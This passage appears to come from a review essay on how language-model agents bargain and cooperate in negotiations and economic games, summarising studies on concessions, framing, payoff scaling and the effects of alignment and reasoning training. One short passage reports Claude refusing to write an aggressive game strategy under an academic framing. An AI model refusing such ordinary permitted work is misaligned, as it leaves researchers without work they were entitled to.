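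The players reached these totals in different ways. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and proposed trades that brought them little or no gain, or even a loss. Other players rarely refused these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and other players often refused.

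For example, suppose that a red chip is worth 20 cents to the player making the offer and 80 cents to the player receiving it. Trades in the three styles might look like this:

| Offer | Style | Proposer gains | Receiver gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 red for 5 green | People | $1.50 | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| 5 red for 2 green | Language models | $0.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 5 red for 7 green | Bayesian agents | $2.50 | $0.50 | $3.00 |

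All three trades create the same surplus, so players could behave very differently and still finish with similar totals. This also hid how much agents lose by conceding. Each group contained only one kind of player, so whatever a GPT-4o agent gave away went to another GPT-4o agent. In a mixed game, it would have gone to a different kind of player.

The same three players could trade several times within a game, so a player might have made a generous offer to get better trades later. This seems unlikely, because nobody knew what the chips were worth to anyone else. A receiver could see that it was getting five chips for two, but not whether the proposer had given up anything of value. The even exchanges that people preferred weren't necessarily fair either, but equal numbers of chips were the only sign of fairness that every player could see.

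*LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four language models with people, found nearly the opposite fault. The models took positions at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible and stuck to fixed targets whether their bargaining position was strong or weak, while people adjusted to the situation. The type of game may partly explain why the two experiments differ. A player in the chip game has to propose a complete trade that somebody will accept at once, whereas a haggler can open with an extreme price and come down later, as people do in many written examples. The models in both experiments seemed not to base their offers on a careful estimate of what the other side would accept.

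Later models bargain better. *PieArena* (2026) started from 326 chat models, screened them for ability to do the task, and collected more than 25,000 negotiations between agents and 167 sessions with people at an elite business school. Fixed formulas determined the value of each deal, so no judge was needed. Frontier agents performed at the level of MBA students. In a short announcement, *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs*, the researchers wrote that the agents they had built outperformed trained Yale students. If such an agent gives way to a partner, we can no longer assume that it lacks the skill to hold out.

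### Errors, soft sellers and stronger models

With weaker models, a lack of skill is often the best explanation. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent whose user wanted to spend 500 dollars on an iPhone. It negotiated the usual price of 1,000 dollars down to 900 and bought the phone, 400 dollars over budget. This helped the seller, but it was not an attempt to build goodwill. In the same research, sellers with weaker agents earned up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equally capable agents.

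*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the supply-chain study mentioned earlier, measured such errors in 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a total payment with a supplier who didn't. The models reached a deal 98.9% of the time. Negotiations between the weakest models ended in a contract that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and never for the developers' best models.

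The best models took longer to agree than the weakest, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75, but they found contracts worth 98.9% of the maximum joint surplus instead of 91.0%, before counting losses from delay. A near-perfect deal rate can therefore come from agents that keep looking for better terms as well as from agents that accept too much. However, rational players would have needed only 1.25 rounds, and the models lost between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus through delay.

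Stronger models did not always get the larger share. When two copies of the same model negotiated, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's best model was also the weakest seller against other developers' best models, keeping 27% of the surplus, while Google's kept 48%. The Qwen seller gave up most of the surplus with no prospect of later business, so a similar concession to a regular customer would not be evidence of concern for the relationship.

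The researchers conclude that a model's developer predicts who gets the surplus more reliably than its general capability does. But the average buyer's share ranged from 53% to 91% among the Qwen models, a wider gap than that between the Qwen and OpenAI averages. Affonso's finding that cooperation and bargaining demands are largely separate traits is another reason not to judge an agent by a single label. On 5 December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) announced another comparison, among five leading models, without naming them or the winner.

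The models took into account how much value they would lose by waiting. The discount factors in the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. Rubinstein's theory also makes the division depend on patience, so the models look more strategic here than Tewolde and colleagues' agents, which largely ignored the chance of another round. The two tasks differ, however, because an agent that protects its reputation must value future deals that nobody has offered yet.

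### Conceding to beat a rival

So far, each agent has had to satisfy only its partner. In a market, it may also have to offer better terms than its competitors, so a concession can be worthwhile even if the partner would have accepted less. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which every shipper negotiated with every carrier at the same time. A program then paired them, favoring the lowest agreed price for each shipper and the highest for each carrier.

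A carrier that bargains better can still earn less if a competitor offers the shipper a lower price. Suppose the reference price for a route is 2,000 dollars, and a shipper agrees on 2,080 with one carrier and 2,040 with another. If the shipper takes the cheaper offer and the first carrier finds no other match, the first earns nothing, while the second earns 40 dollars over the reference price. A program that had learned to bargain only in isolated negotiations had this problem when shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them. The share of negotiations in which it won a shipment fell from 62% to 16%.

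The researchers also entered nine language models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They compared each model, as shipper and as carrier, with the two strongest of the specially designed programs. The language models did significantly worse in 32 of the 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. As with the Bayesian agents in the chip game, a program designed for the task can still beat a general model of modest size. It's unclear from this result how frontier models, which are much larger, would do. Slowness explains at least one of the failures, since a version of DeepSeek-R1 kept running past the 90-second limit and found a match only 2.5% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average profit of any shipper, though its lead could be due to chance.

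A seller with several possible buyers may be tempted to take the first acceptable offer instead of looking for a buyer who would pay more. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) finds that general-purpose models tend to do this, closing as many deals as they can at the expense of total surplus, which the paper calls an agreeableness bias. They do so even with buyers they will never see again, though the behavior might make them look like good long-term partners.

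### A marketplace among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let agents trade people's actual belongings, whereas most of these experiments used imaginary goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each had a budget of $100. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

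Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, represented everyone in two of the runs, including the only one whose sales were carried out. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The employees didn't know about this difference until the end. The comparison between the models therefore relies on simulated sales of items that people really owned.

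Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. Among items that sold in at least two runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Both differences are about a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, a Haiku agent asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and let a buyer bargain it down to $35. An Opus agent asked $60 for the same ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid.

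Instructions about bargaining style seemed to matter much less. One employee told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Agents with aggressive instructions were not significantly more likely to sell an item, and they didn't buy for significantly less. They sold for about $6 more, but their owners had also asked for about $26 more in the interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference was not significant. Some owners may have set a high price because they wanted to bargain hard, so this adjustment could remove part of the effect of a tough approach.

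This seems to conflict with the clear effects of instructions in the MIT competition. But the MIT entrants had tested and refined whole strategies, all the agents ran on the same model, and there were enough negotiations to detect small differences. With 69 people, Anthropic could easily have missed a moderate effect. Anthropic doubts that the agents were bad at following instructions, noting that one spoke as a down-on-his-luck cowboy throughout, as its owner had requested. But that instruction affected only the wording, and an agent might adopt a tough or folksy tone while making much the same offers as before.

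In Anthropic's later *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book, and their agents traded the books after a chat of about five minutes. The researchers reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected how well the agents negotiated more than the instructions did. The agents' main difficulty was that they didn't know enough about their owners' tastes. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An agent can therefore make a poor trade because it misjudges what its owner wants, rather than because it is too generous.

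In *Project Deal*, the agents would not deal with each other again, but their owners worked in the same office, so the market wasn't a pure case of strangers bargaining once. One employee asked Claude to make sure to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", because the other traders were colleagues. For that person, giving up a few dollars on a sale could be a sensible way to keep colleagues' goodwill. Anthropic could test whether agents take this into account by running the same market among strangers and checking whether the agents bargain harder.

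The employees' answers suggest that small concessions might not have earned much goodwill anyway, because people won't feel grateful or resentful over a few dollars they don't notice. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the two mixed runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance.

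## Do choices follow the incentives or the wording?

Agents often conceded in single negotiations, where they had no future dealings to protect. They may have been copying how people haggle rather than weighing their own gains. Researchers can test this by changing one part of the prompt at a time. A strategic agent should respond to changes in the payoffs, the number of rounds or the partner but ignore a new cover story, while an agent that follows surface patterns should do the reverse.

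*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes two prompts that present the same incentives in different words. Both describe ten rounds with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and tell the agent to maximise its total points. One names the prisoner's dilemma and offers the options "cooperate" and "defect". The other leaves out the name and offers a choice between cooperating fairly with another participant and exploiting them for personal gain. An agent that aims only to maximise its points should play both games the same way, unless it expects the wording to influence its partner.

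In the opposite test, the story stays the same and the payoffs change. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) lists a prisoner's dilemma and a harmony game that use the same four numbers in a different order:

| Your choice and your partner's | Your points in the prisoner's dilemma | Your points in harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 | 10 |
| You cooperate, partner defects | 2 | 3 |
| You defect, partner cooperates | 10 | 5 |
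| Both defect | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 5 more points than cooperating if the partner cooperates and 1 more if the partner defects. In the harmony game, cooperating earns more than defecting by the same amounts. An agent that cooperates in both games may have a general preference for cooperating, but one that defects in both gives up points in harmony without gaining anything in return.

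### Friends and business partners

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) reports an early experiment that varied both the story and the payoffs. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift, the stag hunt and harmony. Each game came with five stories, including a summit between heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives and a chat between friends. Each model played each of the 20 combinations of game and story 300 times.

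GPT-4's choices depended mostly on the game. It always cooperated in the harmony game, and with most stories it also cooperated in the stag hunt but defected in snowdrift and the prisoner's dilemma. It could have made these choices just by checking whether mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than exploiting a cooperator. That check is too simple for snowdrift, where a player does better by cooperating if its partner defects.

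When the prompt included a story about friends, GPT-4 cooperated in every game, including the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the payoffs. It also wrote about the value of a long-term relationship, although the rules gave it no reason to expect one. An agent can therefore sound as if it is protecting its reputation just because the prompt mentions a friend.

Lorè and Heydari found that the story affected GPT-3.5's choices more than the payoffs did, but neither had much effect. They scored how much each game and story helped predict a model's choices, and the scores add up to 0.05 for GPT-3.5 and 0.88 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 tended to defect whatever the situation, even in the harmony game. The researchers limited answers to 50 tokens (a few dozen words) for the OpenAI models and 8 for Llama 2, which left little room for written reasoning.

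*Same Game, Different Story* later estimated that a story about friends raises cooperation by 31 percentage points compared with a business story. The estimate reuses published rates, apparently Lorè and Heydari's, so it isn't an independent replication. The paper also reduces the estimated sensitivity by 30% to be cautious.

Stories still affect newer models' choices. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn risks from AI into stories with the structure of well-known games, including 490 single-round prisoner's dilemmas. In one dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of the dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 75% and GPT-5.2 in 59%, although recent models mostly defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round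 dilemmas with neutral labels.

Wording alone may not explain that difference. Tewolde and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own points, but an arms race harms people who are not players in the game. A model that accepts limits on weapons may be taking those people into account.

The table shows how often five models cooperated in this experiment and in Affonso's ten-round games, which had neutral labels.

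| Model | Neutral labels, ten rounds (Affonso) | Stories, single round (Cobben and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 49% |

The two Gemini models cooperated when there were later rounds and mostly defected when there were none, as a strategic cooperator would. The two small OpenAI models did the opposite, cooperating far more in single rounds than in repeated games. The experiments differ in several ways, and Affonso's rates also cover group dilemmas, so we can't be sure that the stories caused the reversal. But the number of rounds can't explain it, since a selfish player has less reason to cooperate when there are no later rounds to gain from.

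### The same game in different units

The story around a game can raise considerations that the payoffs leave out, but rescaling the payoffs shouldn't. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This is like stating a price in cents instead of dollars, so an agent that cares only about its payoffs should behave the same at every scale.

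The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, announces ten rounds and asks each agent to keep its total penalty low. Before scaling, the agent's penalties are:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose A** | 6 | 0 |
| **You choose B** | 10 | 2 |

Option A always brings an agent the lower penalty, whatever the other agent chooses, so choosing it counts as defecting. If both agents choose B, they each get a penalty of 2 instead of the 6 they would get if both chose A, so B counts as cooperating. Five models played a total of 10,000 games against copies of themselves in five languages. The prompt also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish.

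The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two columns show the cooperation rate of "cooperative" agents minus that of "selfish" ones, in percentage points. Stakes are small when no penalty is greater than 1.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Effect of "cooperative", small stakes | Effect of "cooperative", larger stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
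| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

All five models violated the prediction, but in different ways. Grok mostly defected at the smallest stakes and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperated more as the stakes grew, while Qwen3 cooperated slightly less. The largest changes came at or below the original scale. Increasing the penalties from there into the thousands had no consistent effect.

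Han and colleagues also compared each agent's moves with four simple strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat, and repeating a move after a good result but switching after a bad one. When the moves alone didn't identify a strategy, a classifier trained on simulated games chose the closest one. About 95% of the games it labelled as tit-for-tat fitted none of the four exactly, so those labels are weak evidence that models use tit-for-tat. Constant cooperation and constant defection were easier to identify. The share of play that most resembled constant defection fell from 44% at the smallest stakes to 28% at the largest, mainly because of GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok.

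An evolutionary model of the same game predicts the opposite, with constant defection rising from 27% to 100%. In this model, players compare scores and sometimes copy each other's strategies. Under the standard copying rule, with the researchers' main setting, a player has a 60% chance of copying someone who scored 4 points more. If all payoffs are a hundredth as large, the chance is barely above 50%, so copying is almost random. If they are ten times as large, it is 98%, and the more profitable strategy spreads quickly. The language models never copied one another, so the opposite trends don't mean that they resisted a pressure to defect. Han and colleagues likewise treat the evolutionary model as a comparison, not a test.

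### Training or a misread prompt

One explanation Han and colleagues consider is that developers train their models differently after the initial training on text. They point out that Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish, whatever the stakes. But the main comparison includes only one model from each developer, so it can't separate the effect of this training from that of size, data or other differences between the models. A difference in training also doesn't explain by itself why multiplying the penalties should matter.

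The paper offers three other explanations. The story and the personality line stay the same as the numbers change, so they may affect choices more at some payoff scales than at others. Small decimals may be unfamiliar as payoffs. Or the models may have learned an exaggerated version of how people respond to high stakes. In a small check with Gemini, writing a penalty with an extra decimal place changed cooperation by about 1 percentage point, while making the penalties ten times larger changed it by about 10 points. Formatting alone is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

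The models may also have mistaken the penalties for rewards. The numbers would then still form a prisoner's dilemma, but with the options reversed. Choosing B would earn 10 instead of 6 if the other player chose A, and 2 instead of 0 if the other player chose B, but both players would earn more if both chose A than if both chose B. A selfish agent would choose B and a cooperative one A. Qwen3 and Grok showed this reversal throughout, and all five models showed it at the smallest stakes.

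The Arabic and Chinese prompts even encouraged this mistake, because they listed penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward. The faulty instruction can't fully explain the sensitivity to scale, since four of the five models were most sensitive in English, where the instruction was correct. The researchers checked that they had recorded the options and penalties correctly, but this doesn't show that the models understood them. They could test for the mistake by subtracting each penalty from 10 and presenting the results as rewards. If Grok misread the game at larger stakes, its 91% "cooperation" was an attempt to exploit its partner.

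### Strategies written in advance

The wording of a prompt can also affect an entire strategy. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. For each type of prompt, the models wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which GPT-4o then turned into programs.

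One prompt described the game directly, and another also had the model criticise and revise its strategy. A third used a story, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, without terms from game theory. The model wrote a plan for the story and then adapted that plan to the game.

The researchers put these strategies into populations of 12 players, eight of them aggressive. After every player had played all the others, a copy of one player, usually a successful one, replaced a player chosen at random. This continued until only one attitude was left. If attitude made no difference, the aggressive players would take over in 67% of runs. The table shows how often they did with GPT-4o's strategies, normally and when 10% of moves were random mistakes.

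| Prompt | No mistakes | With mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct description | 66% | 59% |
| Description and revision | 49% | 63% |
| Story | 35% | 60% |

The average scores help explain the first column. With the direct prompt, aggressive and cooperative players in the starting population would both earn about 1.94 points per round. With the story, an aggressive player would earn 1.89 and a cooperative one 2.29. The story led to aggressive strategies that did worse against each other and cooperative strategies that did better against aggressive ones.

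The wording therefore affected which attitude won, although the payoffs stayed the same. But the effect disappeared when players made mistakes, and revision had the opposite effect on Claude's strategies, raising the aggressive share of wins from 36% to 50%. Each result also comes from a single set of 25 strategies per attitude, so a few unusually good or bad ones could explain part of the difference.

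Wording had a more obvious effect in a study by Willis and colleagues. When their story was about academic researchers who could share or hide their findings, Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy. It stopped refusing when they moved the same situation to commercial engineering.

### Familiar and unfamiliar games

A model may also choose well because it remembers the game. Neutral labels make this less likely. Gao and Raffo, for example, called the options blue and yellow and didn't mention prisons or crimes. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also varies whether the prompt presents the history as a table or a narrative. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes a version in which the prompt ranks the four outcomes for each player without giving numbers. Han and colleagues suggest a similar version of their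 own game, which would show how much of the effect depends on having numbers.

Disguising a game doesn't always change how a model plays it. GPT-4 remained unforgiving when Akata and colleagues changed the labels and the story. The disguise may not always hide the game either, because its structure is still visible. Willis and colleagues' models seemed to recognise that ideas from game theory applied even when the game was presented as a story.

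A good human player would recognise a familiar game, and a model can reasonably do the same. It makes a mistake when it applies a remembered answer to a game that only looks similar. Lorè and Heydari saw this in GPT-4, which often described other games as versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

A model cannot solve randomly generated games by recalling known answers. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on random games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The model had to give the best strategies for both players. It had answered perfectly on textbook games. On random games, even with the best of four attempts counted, it succeeded 34% of the time with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Adding three solved examples to the prompt reduced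 its success in the two-option games to 10%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the model was recalling answers to the textbook games instead of calculating them. This is plausible, but many of the random games are also harder to solve. Suppose your first option wins 3 or loses 1, depending on the opponent's choice, and your second loses 2 or wins 1. The best strategy is to choose randomly, picking the first option with probability 3/7. Solving a prisoner's dilemma only requires comparing a few numbers. The result also comes from one small model, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

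Payne and Alloui-Cros also argue that if OpenAI's and Google's models were only repeating what was in their training data, they should have played the prisoner's dilemma alike, since both were presumably trained on the same books about it. Instead, they played very differently. However, other differences in training could give two models different habits without either of them reasoning. The models' success against unfamiliar opponents, mentioned earlier, is better evidence of real reasoning.

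### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent also needs to use what it knows about its partner. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether Qwen3-235B agents do this when negotiating the sale of a car. The agents had to agree on ten terms, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date, and each had private priorities. In some negotiations, the prompt gave the buyer, the seller or both a ranked summary of the other side's priorities.

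This information should help the agent that receives it. For example, a seller that learns the buyer cares most about the warranty can offer a better one in return for a higher price. The table shows the average result over 100 negotiations per condition, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
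|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The seller didn't benefit from knowing what the buyer wanted. When only the seller had this information, the buyer's average result rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is clear, but the seller's loss could be due to chance. These averages appear to cover only completed deals. If we count failed negotiations as zero, the buyer's result hardly changes (from 0.57 to 0.56), while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31.

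The informed agents had understood the information. Another language model compared the priorities in their written reasoning with the real ones, and by the middle of the negotiation their accuracy was above roughly 0.7. But their offers made poor use of this knowledge. Sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted, usually without improving the terms that mattered most to themselves. When the two sides preferred different versions of a feature such as the interior or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost no extra money for it.

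The final price was closely related to the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either agent cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues see this as anchoring, in which an early number pulls later offers towards it. A first offer is part of the negotiation, so a sensible agent may learn something from it, but the offer shouldn't matter more than the agent's own priorities.

The researchers then required both agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. Among informed agents, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, which could be chance, and the deals were no more efficient. The agents could describe a sensible exchange, but their plans often didn't fit together. Sarker and colleagues' agents had a similar problem. They knew whom to distrust but reached no more deals without advice.

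The same gap appears in much simpler games. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeatedly against an opponent that chose between two options with fixed, hidden probabilities. They trained a simple program to read a model's estimate of those probabilities from its internal activity. Acting on that estimate would have earned more than the model's own choices in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, partly because it favoured certain option letters.

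Sobotka and colleagues also presented the game as a financial decision, and the estimates were still more accurate than the models' own answers. The information therefore survived the rewording, but the models used it badly when choosing. The prompt called for a single-letter reply, so they couldn't work out the answer in writing. The car buyers and sellers did write out their reasoning, which suggests that the lack of written reasoning is not the only cause.

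Zhang and colleagues designed their haggling test, TERMS-Bench, to show more precisely why an agent falls short. They can tell the agent its scripted partner's true price limit, urgency and attitude, then compare the agent's result with that of the best possible strategy. If the agent still does worse, misjudging its partner can't be the reason.

### The comparison with people

Framing also influences people. Lorè and Heydari cite an experiment in which people made different choices when the same game was presented as a Wall Street venture or a community endeavour. We don't conclude from this that people can't reason strategically, and a defender of these models could argue that the same applies to them. The game's name may even help a player predict its partner's choice.

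This defence works better for changes of story than for changes of units, because multiplying all the penalties by 100 gives no information about the partner. In experiments with people, raising the stakes usually has modest effects. According to Han and colleagues, contributions to a public good hardly change, and people reject somewhat fewer unfair offers when the sums are very large. Grok's cooperation rate, by contrast, varied by 64 percentage points. But the human experiments changed how much money people could win, while Han and colleagues changed only the numbers in a prompt. A fairer comparison would give people the same game with larger numbers and the same real payment.

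Partial sensitivity to incentives is still evidence of some strategic reasoning. The agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* took the cost of waiting into account, but their results also depended on how they communicated. When two copies of GPT-5 Mini could exchange only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51%, while the split between Google's stronger models shifted in the seller's favour. The payoffs were the same with and without conversation, although agents limited to numerical offers also had no chance to persuade each other.

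Other evidence gives less support to the idea that choices follow the incentives. The agents tested by Tewolde and colleagues largely ignored the chance of another round, and *Playing Against the Machine* describes earlier work in which models responded little to the reward for cooperating. Either foresight or a memorised rule could explain why agents defect in the last round.

The most informative experiments vary both the story and the payoffs, because they show which one an agent follows when they conflict. In 2023, when the story was about business, GPT-4 mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma and always cooperated in the harmony game, so it couldn't have relied on wording alone. But when the prisoner's dilemma was between friends, it followed the story rather than the payoffs.

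## How training and explicit reasoning change cooperation

GPT-4 cooperated with a "friend" at its own expense because of a tendency it learned in training. Developers usually train a language model in three stages, and each could lead to cooperative play for a different reason.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of mostly human text, and the result is called a base model. People write about favours, grudges, bluffs and broken deals, so we expect a base model to reproduce all of these, along with textbook passages about the prisoner's dilemma. In the second stage, often called alignment, developers train the model on sample answers and on people's ratings of its own answers. Raters tend to prefer polite, fair and helpful answers, so this training might produce an agent that cooperates even when it has nothing to gain later.

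The third stage is reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The model writes out its reasoning before answering mathematics or programming problems, and gets a reward when the answer is right. If it then treats a game as another such problem, it should look for the choice that scores the most points. That means defecting in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, but often cooperating in a repeated one that is likely to continue.

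### Base models and aligned models

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with aligned versions from the same developers. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made, and did not play any games themselves. Most of these decisions came from GLEE's bargaining, persuasion and price negotiation games and from Akata and colleagues' ten-round games. For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history so far, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice, such as "accept" or "reject". They scored each model by how strongly these probabilities correlated with people's choices.

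The table shows how many pairs each version won, excluding pairs that predicted poorly or rarely produced a valid answer. The last two rows come from separate sets of human choices.

| Human decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Ten-round prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes | 81 | 13 |
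| Single-round two-choice games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal appeared within the longer games. In bargaining, the aligned models won 61 to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. The base models also kept their advantage when both versions got prompts in the same format.

The researchers conclude that alignment moves a model's expectations towards how people ought to behave and away from how they do behave once they have a history with someone. "Ought to" could refer to the fairness and cooperation that raters approve of, or to the Nash equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect. In single-round games, the aligned models' predictions were closer to the equilibrium, so the results don't show that alignment makes models expect more cooperation. A correlation couldn't show this anyway, because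 it would be the same for a model that overestimated cooperation by 20 percentage points in every round as for one that was exactly right.

The results suggest that models learn from human text, before any alignment training, how people respond to a partner's record. They also suggest a weakness in aligned agents, although predicting a choice is different from making one. A seller that underestimates how long a cheated buyer will stay away would undervalue its own reputation.

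### Reasoning models in public goods games

Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning models, which are trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, cooperate less than other models.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, first tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, in a single-round public goods game. Four players split a doubled pool equally, so each got back half of every point it gave. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half.

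Longer reasoning may not be the whole explanation, because the plan the model follows can include an instruction to be selfish. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in the researchers' example the last of five steps was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest".

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from four developers. They added the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other must accept the split. Each table cell shows the result without reasoning, followed by the result with reasoning.

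| Models | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game | Share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |

The largest drops in cooperation are between separately released models, which may differ in much besides reasoning. The comparison for Claude is cleaner because it uses the same model with extended thinking on and off. Turning thinking on lowered cooperation by only 4 to 6 percentage points in the first two games.

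DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma without extended reasoning, yet it gave away half its money in the dictator game. A general concern for others does not easily explain this. A player who gives a point in the dictator game loses one point and the other player gains one, while a player who gives a point in the public goods game loses only half a point and the other three players gain 1.5 points between them. DeepSeek-V3 may have expected the others to keep their points, or it may have repeated the usual answer to each well-known game.

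In ten-round public goods games, agents in groups of four GPT-4o agents finished with an average of 3,932 points each, compared with 740 in groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but GPT-4o's contributions then declined and all the agents ended up worse off. The researchers told the agents only that "future interactions are uncertain", not that the game would be repeated, so the result is weak evidence about what o1 would do if it knew it had a reputation to protect.

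In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a longer game with seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent got 20 tokens, chose one of two groups, and decided how much to contribute to that group's pool. The pool grew by 60% before the group's members shared it. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took away 3. Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

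| Model | Average contribution | Choices to give 5 tokens or fewer | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
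| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

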